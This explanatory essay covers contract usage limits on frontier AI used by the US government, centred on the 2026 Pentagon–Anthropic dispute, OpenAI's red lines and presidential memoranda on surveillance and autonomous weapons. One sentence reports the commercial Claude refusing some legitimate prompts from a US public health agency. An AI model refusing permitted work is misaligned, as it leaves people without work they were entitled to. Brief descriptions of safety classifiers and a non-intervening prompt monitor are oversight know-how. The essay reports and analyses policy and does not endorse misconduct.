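# Whom usage limits protect in government contracts for frontier AI

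## How governments contract for frontier AI, and whom usage terms can protect

Governments buy frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems available, from the private companies that develop them, and the contract can forbid some uses. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, supplies the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) on terms that rule out intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" (OpenAI, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, 2026). A German citizen living in Berlin is neither a U.S. person nor a U.S. national, so this clause would not forbid a Pentagon analyst from using the model to follow that citizen around the city, though some other law or contract term might.

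People who accept that a contract may limit what a government does with AI still disagree over whether the limits should cover the person in Berlin, and whether the supplier, the purchasing government or a legislature should set them. Most of the public evidence is American. In 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over such terms, and the lawsuits that followed made public emails and policies that would normally have stayed confidential.

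### The people a limit can protect

Usage limits are contract terms that forbid certain uses of a model. They can protect the officials who use the model, people in the buyer's country, and people abroad.

Officials mostly need protection from the model's mistakes. Anthropic believed that Claude could end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended" if the Pentagon used it for mass surveillance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An analyst who meant to stay within the rules could break them without knowing it. OpenAI's contract also helps officials by barring the model from taking over high-stakes decisions where law or policy requires human approval, so the decision stays with the person who has to answer for it.

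Limits on surveillance usually cover people in the buyer's own country. OpenAI's contract also bars the use of its models for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act (which restricts the use of the armed forces as police) and other law allow it.

Usage terms give people abroad more mixed protection. Under Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), the company may let selected government bodies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, while its ban on domestic surveillance stays in place. The person in Berlin could be a subject of that analysis. However, a limit on autonomous weapons covers anyone in any country who might be in the weapon's path, including the soldiers who field it.

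Usage terms can protect people based on their citizenship, residence or location, or they can prohibit an activity regardless of whom it affects. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans", and in everyday speech "Americans" means US citizens. US surveillance law uses both citizenship and residence to define a *U.S. person*. The term covers citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders), and certain US companies and associations. A German engineer with a green card who works in Chicago is a U.S. person, but a German student in Boston on a visa is not. An American who moves to Berlin remains a U.S. person because the definition doesn't depend on where the person is.

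Four people show how far the choice matters:

| Person | Limit covers US citizens | Limit covers U.S. persons | Limit covers people inside the United States | Limit forbids the activity itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen living in Berlin | Protected | Protected | Not protected | Protected |
| German with a green card in Chicago | Not protected | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| German student on a visa in Boston | Not protected | Not protected | Protected | Protected |
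| German citizen living in Berlin | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Protected |

Real clauses combine these criteria. In OpenAI's wording, "domestic" suggests location and "U.S. persons and nationals" refers to legal status, so on a plain reading a person might have to meet both conditions to be protected. Limits can also depend on scale. Anthropic and OpenAI each list *mass* surveillance among their "red lines", the companies' term for limits they say they will not give up. OpenAI's red line against directing autonomous weapons has no qualifier about scale or nationality.

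### From the developer to the official's screen

Several layers of terms and controls lie between the company that trains a model and the official who uses it, and any of these layers can limit how the model is used.

A usage policy is a developer's published rules on what customers may and may not do with its models. Anthropic will tailor its rules for a government customer if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. It says it considers the model's suitability for the job, the agency's legal powers, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, the agency's willingness to keep talking to the company, and the extent of independent and democratic oversight of the agency. As of March 2026, Anthropic's page on these exceptions offered them only for models at AI Safety Level 2, a low level on the company's risk scale. The Pentagon's version of the policy allowed more than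 the page's example, which was foreign intelligence analysis. By January 2026 it also permitted offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection, though it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In July 2026, OpenAI published a comparable set of principles for national security and law enforcement work. OpenAI will not support certain uses, including "mass domestic surveillance". OpenAI wrote that the principles cover current and future partnerships, including its work with the Pentagon.

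A customer as large as the Pentagon can also negotiate a contract that may loosen the usage policy or add to it. The Pentagon prefers the standard "any lawful use" ("all lawful purposes" in some documents), which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier. OpenAI's contract allows use for all lawful purposes but also sets specific restrictions. Outsiders have seen only parts of these contracts, because OpenAI chose which passages to publish and the government has blacked out much of what it has released.

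The safety stack is the set of technical controls a developer runs around a model: refusals the model learned in training, filters, classifiers (smaller programs that flag or block certain requests) and monitoring. Unlike a usage policy, which relies on the customer to comply, a safety stack can block a prohibited use. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to get the agency suitable access.

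The strength of the safety stack varies by deployment. OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, and wrote that it keeps full discretion over the safety stack, can update its classifiers, and has staff with security clearances involved in the work. Accounts conflict about Claude Gov, the models that Anthropic built for national security customers. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, from early March 2026, the blogger thezvi (2026) described classifiers that could refuse requests and Anthropic engineers who could monitor queries. But in August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded as undisputed that a monitor gives each Claude Gov prompt a risk score, that Anthropic cannot see the scores, and that the monitor cannot intervene. The court's account deserves more weight because it rests on sworn evidence that the government did not rebut. Some of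 the training that shapes the commercial model's behaviour may still carry over, since the court noted that Claude Gov has some of the same protections.

Developers often supply their models to agencies through other companies. An integrator builds the model into a larger system and supplies that system to the agency, and a cloud provider hosts it. The most important integrator for Claude is Palantir, a data-analysis contractor with many military and intelligence customers. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's AI Platform. Palantir hosted the system with support from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's grade for networks that handle secret data.

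Under this arrangement, Palantir and other platform partners, rather than individual officers, accepted Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work. Anthropic's role ended when it handed over the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then tested each new model, without Anthropic's supervision, before anyone used it in operations. An analyst could use Claude every day through Palantir's software without dealing directly with Anthropic.

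### From Palantir's platform to the courts

Claude reached classified networks through Palantir in November 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov through partner platforms in March 2025. The Pentagon made larger purchases that summer. In June it announced an award to OpenAI worth up to $200 million, and in July it announced awards of the same size to Anthropic, Google and xAI, the developer of Grok, as Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) reported. The contract papers date all four awards to July, and people often describe them that way. The Pentagon would reach the combined ceiling of $800 million only if it took up every option in all four agreements.

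The public announcements gave little idea of what the money was for. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes over 400 pages of contract records, many heavily redacted, that were released through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The records show that the four companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for work ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". They also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how well their models performed and where the technology was heading, comment on its AI strategy, join its staff in simulated scenarios, and forecast the risks of coming models. In return, the Pentagon could share test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. Later versions of the contracts added more deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions.

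In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage limit. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that required "any lawful use" terms in the Pentagon's contracts for AI services. The memo was one of three the Pentagon issued that day to speed up its adoption of AI, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept these terms. Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology,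 and Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from covered systems and contracts. Anthropic received the formal letter, dated March 3, on March 4. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, published extracts on February 28, and added the clause on U.S. persons on March 2.

The Pentagon then widened its list of suppliers. On May 1 it announced agreements for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, and the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. Some of these develop models, while others mainly supply chips or cloud computing. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that Oracle joined hours after the first announcement and that, according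 to a Pentagon spokesperson, some of the eight were still settling their terms. The Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay, if anything, or when the models would be available. Anthropic was not on the list, although Claude was already running on classified networks as part of Maven, a Palantir toolkit. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, said the same day that relying on any one partner would be irresponsible.

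Anthropic had by then challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts, because the government had acted under two procurement statutes, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On August 27, the federal district court in Northern California held one designation unlawful. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's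 Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

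## The case for leaving the government free to make any lawful use

The Pentagon insists on "any lawful use" terms because it believes companies should not set rules for the armed forces. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand official policy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, negotiated with Anthropic and has made most of the public case for the policy. They argue that elected and appointed officials are accountable for what the military does and that the law already limits those officials, so a company that adds its own limits is making a decision it has no authority to make. They also argue that supplier limits are dangerous, because troops could lose a tool in the middle of an operation, and unworkable, because the uses of AI keep changing.

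### Who makes the rules

Michael made the democratic argument to reporters in February 2026, while the Pentagon was at an impasse with Anthropic. He said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply. He would not let one company dictate "a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026).

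Michael relied on what he called a robust set of laws for surveillance, and on the Pentagon's own regulations for autonomous weapons, including how a base may respond when a drone swarm arrives faster than people can react. The surveillance laws have stronger democratic standing because Congress would have to vote to change them, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite its own weapons directive. President Trump ordered it to do so in June.

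Michael accepts safeguards but wants them "tuned for military applications". He thinks it makes no sense for a company to sell AI to the military and then keep it from military work. He compared the dispute to one in 2018, when Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse battlefield intelligence, and the company pulled out. Google later returned to military work, and Michael hoped Anthropic would drop its restrictions and keep working with the military too.

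A supplier could reply that declining to sell for one purpose isn't legislating, because the government can still buy elsewhere or build its own system. That reply depends on the government having an alternative. Anthropic's models were the first on the military's classified networks (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*), so for a while one company could decide through its terms what an analyst on those networks was able to do. Since May 2026 the Pentagon has had agreements with eight other companies. The more suppliers it can choose from, the less any one company's refusal amounts to a rule for the whole military.

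### Losing a tool in mid-operation

The military argument starts from dependence on one company. In January 2026 US forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said on a podcast, as reported by Fortune (2026), that Anthropic afterwards asked Palantir about the use of its AI in the operation, and that the extent of the Pentagon's reliance on Anthropic came as a shock. He concluded that he needed a steadier partner for the autonomous systems he expects the military to field. "I need someone who's not going to wig out in the middle," he said, as quoted in Mint's *US drafts strict guidelines for AI companies after Pentagon's clash with Anthropic*.

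Michael had tried to negotiate one use at a time. Over three months he gave Anthropic scenarios, including a Chinese hypersonic missile and a drone swarm, and by his account the company offered an exception for each. He decided that this couldn't work because he couldn't predict what the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. According to SecurityWeek, the Pentagon then began to insist that Anthropic and other AI companies allow all lawful use.

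The most practical argument for allowing any lawful use is probably that a list of exceptions covers only the situations negotiators thought of, and a war will produce others. Exceptions also become harder to follow as the number of suppliers grows. If a targeting platform draws on four companies' models, and each company has its own exceptions, an officer has to know which model the platform is using to know what is allowed. A single standard for every supplier removes that problem.

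The evidence that a supplier might stop a running system is weaker. In Michael's story about the Maduro raid, Anthropic asked a question afterwards, and he did not describe an interruption. The California court noted that the monitor on Claude Gov cannot intervene. Anthropic could still withhold its next model or decline to renew a contract, but that would leave the Pentagon with an ageing tool, which would cause problems more slowly than a system shutting down during a raid.

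Michael also worried that Anthropic's policy preferences might affect what Claude produced, so he did not want the weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin to design weapons with it. An "any lawful use" clause would not settle this, since a model's responses depend largely on its training rather than the contract. The Pentagon seems to have recognized this problem. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in September 2026 on documents in which the Pentagon sought a system that would turn down fewer requests.

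Toh and Mullins share Michael's unease about private companies shaping the conduct of war, but they propose a different remedy. They argue that the military mostly rents its AI and so has limited capacity to oversee the models and data that guide its decisions. Taxpayers funded the development of the Maven Smart System, the command platform that grew out of Project Maven, but Palantir owns it. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain key parts of its AI infrastructure, especially the data systems. If they are right, a contract clause that frees the Pentagon from a supplier's rules can still leave it dependent on that supplier.

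### Hegseth's memo of January 2026

Hegseth's January 9 strategy memo to senior leaders (Department of War, 2026) is mainly about speed. He wanted an "AI-first" force with the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He told his staff to treat data-sharing rules, certification and contracting as possible "blockers", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also ordered programme managers to buy modular systems whose parts they can replace quickly, which would make it easier to drop a supplier.

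The instructions on usage limits take up part of one paragraph near the end, under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services.

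In the same paragraph, Hegseth ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and ordered benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days. He seems to have regarded usage limits and political slant as the same kind of defect, something the manufacturer built into the product that hinders an officer in a lawful task.

Defense One (2026) took the order to mean that AI use need only meet the same legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general. That change matters to anyone who thinks AI needs extra rules because it greatly reduces the work existing activities take. For example, a law written when surveillance took many analysts may permit far more surveillance once a model can do their work.

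The 180 days ran out on July 8, 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the clause. According to a law firm's note on LexBlog about the January memo, the language had not yet been publicly released. In the spring, a procurement official told Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) that contracting for AI was "a developing policy area". The Pentagon was still considering its own measures in March, when the government drafted a similar clause for civilian agencies, according to Reuters' *US draws up strict AI guidelines amid Anthropic clash, FT reports* (2026).

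The Pentagon issued contract templates for AI on October 20, more than three months after the deadline. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes them as implementing a different policy, Trump's orders that models bought by the government be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and mentions no "any lawful use" wording. The Pentagon may have circulated such wording without publishing it.

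The missing clause may matter less than it seems for the largest suppliers, because the Pentagon has negotiated "any lawful use" into individual deals with OpenAI and others. But negotiation leaves room for suppliers to add restrictions, as OpenAI did, and a mandatory standard clause might leave much less.

### Trump's memorandum of June 2026

On June 5, 2026, Trump extended the policy beyond the Pentagon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to what it calls the national security enterprise, meaning the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and other agencies that use national security systems or have a national security role.

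Its main rule for suppliers limits their control of a system after delivery. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to modify it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that kept an off-switch would break this rule even if it promised never to use it.

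Read literally, the rule conflicts more with OpenAI's arrangement than with Anthropic's. OpenAI controls its own safety stack, and a classifier that blocks a request prevents use of the system in a small way. Anthropic's role with Claude Gov ended when it handed the model over. The government could resolve the conflict by approving OpenAI's controls in advance, but then the controls would operate with the government's permission.

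Trump also told agencies to end contracts with any company that has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agencies may terminate for default, which treats the supplier as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The order covers subcontractors, so it would apply to a developer whose model is supplied inside another company's software, as Claude was through Palantir. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to one year where national security requires working with the company, and must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

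It is less clear what conduct would count. In its introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, wrote that agencies must drop companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. The memorandum itself is vaguer. Its policy section never uses the phrase "any lawful use", and it forbids suppliers from having the power to interfere with a system, which is different from the government promising not to use the system in a certain way. A contract could therefore probably still ban domestic surveillance, provided the supplier had no technical means of enforcing the ban. But an agency could read the rule more broadly.

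### The government's own list of forbidden uses

Trump's memorandum also rescinded President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and its "associated guidance". NSM-25 and the framework published with it required human oversight, safety testing and other safeguards for many military and intelligence uses of AI (Breaking Defense, 2024).

The framework also prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to take humans out of decisions about nuclear weapons. It banned systems that infer a person's emotions, although an assessment published by Just Security pointed to the exception for "lawful and justified reasons". On autonomous weapons, the framework mostly deferred to the Pentagon's existing directive, so rescinding the framework removed less there.

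The White House said in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, that it dropped NSM-25 because the older document loaded AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. The US privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), called the new memorandum's language on civil liberties lip service. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity than change because both presidents made human commanders responsible for the use of AI.

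Horowitz is right about command responsibility, but a commander's duty is clearer when there is a public list of prohibited uses as well as a requirement that use be "lawful". Trump ordered a replacement policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, along with a classified annex, but did not require a new list of prohibited uses.

The list's limits on government agencies came from an elected president, which is where Michael says limits should come from, and the next president removed them with one sentence. People who share Michael's democratic view can accept that, since voters had chosen the new president. But such protections last only as long as the officials who want them stay in office, unless Congress writes them into law.

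### Whom this view protects

An "any lawful use" standard protects only the people the law protects, so the protected group changes when the law changes.

Trump's memorandum bars agencies from using American AI to "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and the ban doesn't mention nationality. The next sentence requires respect for the Constitution and for laws that safeguard the privacy of "American citizens". Read literally, that phrase leaves out the German engineer with a green card in Chicago, though statutes that protect U.S. persons still cover that engineer. The White House fact sheet describes the ban as one on unlawful surveillance "against the American people". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* goes further and describes it as a ban on surveillance of US citizens, a limit the text does not contain.

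The wording matters less than these readings suggest, because the ban covers only surveillance that is already unlawful or that nobody with authority has approved. It could in principle cover a German citizen in Berlin, but it would give them only the protection US law already gives foreigners abroad, and that law does little to protect them from intelligence collection.

Anthropic's general usage policy shows what a supplier's limit could add. It prohibited tracking a person's location or communications without consent, and Breaking Defense noted that this covered anyone, not just US citizens. The Pentagon's version of the policy was looser, but a rule like the general one would protect the person in Berlin where American law does not. It is the kind of addition that Michael says no company should make.

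The law of war protects civilians whatever their nationality, so a lawful-use standard protects someone in Berlin better against attack than against surveillance.

The accountability argument also has the least to offer people abroad. The White House describes a chain of command that runs from the American people through the president to the soldier, but Germans can't vote for the president. Supporters could reply that this is true of all foreign policy, and that Germans have their own government to represent them. That is a reason for the United States to owe Germans less than it owes its own citizens, but a much weaker reason for a company with customers in both countries to owe them nothing.

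### Who decides what is lawful

The biggest problem with this view is that the executive usually decides, at least at first, what "lawful" means. Government lawyers approve a surveillance programme or a strike, often in secret, and a court may never review their decision. If they interpret the law generously, the contract allows more too.

Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks Trump's memorandum settled one of the two questions in the Anthropic dispute by giving the government control of a deployed system. In his view, it left open whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress sets the limits of lawful use. Nguyen would give that authority to Congress.

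Other critics distrust the people who now interpret the law. One, quoted by Common Dreams, called the "all lawful purposes" standard "cold comfort" when the Pentagon's leaders had routinely sidelined career military lawyers. Horowitz wrote that a system built on accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances, and that the White House had shown for 18 months that it saw no constraints on executive power.

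The government replies that it obeys the law and that named officials are accountable for its compliance. "We've always complied," Michael said in February. Trump's memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for meeting legal obligations at every level of command. Supporters could add that a company would be a worse judge because it often lacks the classified facts and has commercial interests. Someone would have to interpret the company's rules too, since a phrase like "mass surveillance" has no obvious boundary.

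This reply is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic should have the last word, but a much weaker one to the claim that someone outside the executive should check the government's use. Under Trump's memorandum, responsibility runs up the chain of command to the president, and agencies report their waivers to his advisers. The memorandum also includes the usual clause saying it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a person under surveillance would have to find a remedy in some other law.

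The argument from democracy therefore depends on Congress being willing to write limits. Michael has been wary of Congress on a related question, the regulation of AI companies. In November 2026 he warned that without a clear framework for those companies, "535 legislators" might write a law that could kill the industry, according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He wasn't talking about military use, so he didn't contradict himself.

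A supplier that doubts whether some use is legal could still object, but if it objects repeatedly, an agency might call that a pattern of conduct and end the contract. Emil Michael said in October that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

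## The case for firm limits that protect people at home

Anthropic and OpenAI both want the US military to use their models, and both accept that some of this use will be spying on foreigners. They also want the contract itself to rule out a few uses, but their limit on surveillance protects only Americans. They have given some reasons for this, and other people have added more.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

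Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), published on February 26, the day before the Pentagon's deadline. The statement begins by describing how much military work Anthropic does, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, which by his account had always applied and had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude.

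One exception was mass domestic surveillance, which Amodei called incompatible with democratic values, although he supported "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions". He thought the law had fallen behind. A US agency can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model can combine them into a picture of a person's life, and can do so for millions of people.

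The other exception was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei wrote that current models are not reliable enough for this.

Anthropic added some detail when it sued the government on March 9. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company argued that Congress wrote the surveillance laws before anyone could have imagined these techniques, and that AI makes mistakes more likely and amplifies them. It also said it had never tested Claude for either use.

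The Pentagon describes the limits as much wider. Emil Michael said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic's general policy does forbid designing weapons, but according to the complaint, the company had agreed to almost everything the Pentagon asked for apart from the two exceptions.

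In 2024, well before the dispute, Anthropic announced contractual exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Without these exceptions, its general ban on surveillance without consent would rule out much of what an intelligence agency does. Anthropic's examples of permitted work were fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent it.

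The 2024 announcement listed several restrictions that would stay in force, including those on censorship and disinformation, but did not mention domestic surveillance. The March 2026 version of Anthropic's exceptions page did list it. Listing it probably didn't change the policy, because the general ban on surveillance without consent still covered anything outside the exception. Anthropic started with a rule that protected everyone, then made an exception for foreign intelligence that left the protection for Americans in place.

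### OpenAI's three red lines

OpenAI has the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third that applies regardless of nationality. The third is against high-stakes automated decisions, such as those made by "social credit" systems, which score citizens on their behaviour.

The companies differ more over method. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*, Altman said that Anthropic seemed to want specific prohibitions in the contract, whereas OpenAI was comfortable citing the laws that apply. OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, so the contract only had to make this explicit.

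OpenAI also relies on its own safety stack. It claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. It said other labs had weakened their models' guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies.

Semafor reported that Altman, despite his deference to the government, said OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution". That pledge doesn't settle what happens with surveillance that is already legal, which was Anthropic's main worry.

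### Reasons for stopping at the border

The best argument for a domestic limit is that citizens are supposed to control their government, and a government that watches them can stop them from doing so. Amodei made this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that a government with powerful AI might be able to list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who had never said so openly. Democracies have safeguards against turning their soldiers and spies on their own population, but AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around those safeguards. Amodei's rule is to use AI for national defence except in ways that would make democracies more like their autocratic adversaries.

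OpenAI has published much less about why the border matters. Outsiders have made the accountability argument more bluntly. Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic* cited a New York Times report that the Department of Homeland Security had sent subpoenas to Google, Reddit, Meta and Discord for information on users who had criticized ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. The subpoenas are evidence that the administration was willing to look for its critics, but they involve a different department and an old-fashioned method.

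In an older case, the Pentagon's own Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it had searched Americans' phone location data, bought without a warrant, for five investigations within 30 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). Five investigations is a small number, but an AI model could handle far more.

Another reason to limit the protections to people at home is that spying abroad is an accepted function of the state. Both companies accept it, though on different grounds. Altman said he didn't like the US military's surveillance of foreigners but had accepted that some would happen. He added that foreign governments try to do the same to Americans and that the decision wasn't his to make. His remarks explain why OpenAI goes along with foreign surveillance but don't justify the practice.

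Amodei's justification is that democracies need AI to defend themselves, and he wants their intelligence services to be able to weaken autocracies from the inside. This is a good reason to help the Pentagon spy on the Chinese government but a weaker one to help it follow a German citizen around Berlin. Anthropic's exceptions don't distinguish between allies and adversaries.

Amodei could reply that democracies have always spied on foreigners, including allies, so doing it doesn't make them more like autocracies. However, countries came to accept foreign spying when agencies could read only a fraction of what they collected. If AI turns lawful surveillance at home into something new, it presumably does the same abroad. Amodei also suggests in his essay that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity, and crimes against humanity can be committed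 against people of any nationality.

A domestic limit also has support in US law and politics. OpenAI's contract cites the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the main surveillance statutes. Anthropic wants to forbid some surveillance that is legal, so it can't rely on the law in the same way and appeals to politics instead. Amodei noted that the purchase of Americans' data had met opposition from both parties in Congress. Transformer claimed that mass surveillance has never been very popular with the US public, but cited no poll.

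The most practical reason for a domestic limit may be that it is easier to negotiate, though neither company says so. Foreign intelligence is a core job of the agencies that buy these models, so a supplier that refused to help with it would lose much of their business. A domestic limit should restrict the government far less, since defence officials said they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). This practical advantage is not a reason to think that foreigners matter less.

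### Foreign residents and visitors

Anthropic's wording is inconsistent about who counts as at home. Its complaint refers to surveillance of "Americans", to data about "American citizens", and to surveilling "U.S. persons at scale". Only the last phrase clearly covers the German engineer with a green card in Chicago. None covers the German student in Boston, who would have to rely on the word "domestic" in Amodei's statement.

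The accountability argument supports protecting more people than just citizens, because people who can't vote can still hold a government to account by reporting on it, suing it and protesting against it. The German engineer and the German student in the United States can do all of these, though an argument based only on voting would leave them out and protect only the American in Berlin. Surveillance of the two Germans would also pick up the Americans they talk to.

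The government also has more power over people inside the country, because it can arrest them or, if they are foreign, deport them. A student who could lose a visa for attending a protest may need protection from surveillance more than a citizen does. So the argument seems to call for a limit that covers everyone in the United States as well as Americans abroad. The law already provides some of this protection. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which authorizes surveillance of foreigners abroad, forbids targeting anyone believed to be in the United States.

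The argument does little for a German in Berlin, unless that person is, say, a journalist investigating the US government.

### The weapons limit

The reasons for limiting protection to people at home don't explain the limit on autonomous weapons, which protects people of any nationality. Amodei's main reason for that limit in February was reliability. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* reported that Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, took Anthropic's willingness to do this work as a sign that the dispute was more about personalities and politics than policy.

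If reliability were the only reason, the limit would lapse once the models passed the right tests. Amodei also wrote that these weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist, because they can't be trusted to exercise the judgment of trained troops. This objection could outlast the one about reliability, and it also applies both at home and abroad.

Amodei's January essay gives a reason that has more to do with the border. He feared that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run an army of drones without needing anyone else to carry out their orders. Better models would increase this danger. His reason repeats the accountability argument, and it mainly concerns what a government might do to its own people.

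Later in 2026, Amodei applied this reasoning in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he proposed banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by police. He saw a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries, but "no justification for their use against Americans". For these weapons in general, he proposed accountability rules instead of a ban, such as requiring the weapons to respond to court orders, or giving a legal panel or the judiciary an off switch.

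These were proposals for legislation, and Anthropic has not narrowed its own limit to match. But they suggest that if fully autonomous weapons became reliable enough, the company might accept their use abroad and oppose it only at home. The person in Berlin would then lose the only protection that both companies' red lines now offer regardless of nationality.

### What counts as mass surveillance

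Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the legal publication Lawfare, supported Anthropic's lawsuit but thought the company's red lines needed work. In *The Situation* (2026), he suspected that the weapons dispute was largely hypothetical, because the military doesn't currently use fully autonomous weapons. He also asked whether Anthropic would really object to more autonomy in systems that shoot down drones and missiles. Those systems target machines, but the falling debris regularly kills people.

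Wittes thought the surveillance limit was the bigger problem, because "mass surveillance" has no definition in American surveillance law. Cameras at the Pentagon's entrance that compare every visitor's face with images of known terrorists are a form of mass surveillance, and they are legal. He was also unsure whether Anthropic objected only to collecting data or to analysing it as well. A ban on analysis might stop the military from studying where Americans live in an area it is thinking of bombing.

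Wittes proposed a narrower definition, under which Claude should not help to covertly gather bulk data on a large number of "American nationals" without a warrant or other legal process. The restriction would cover satellite images and medical records as well as communications, but not the analysis of data the government already held.

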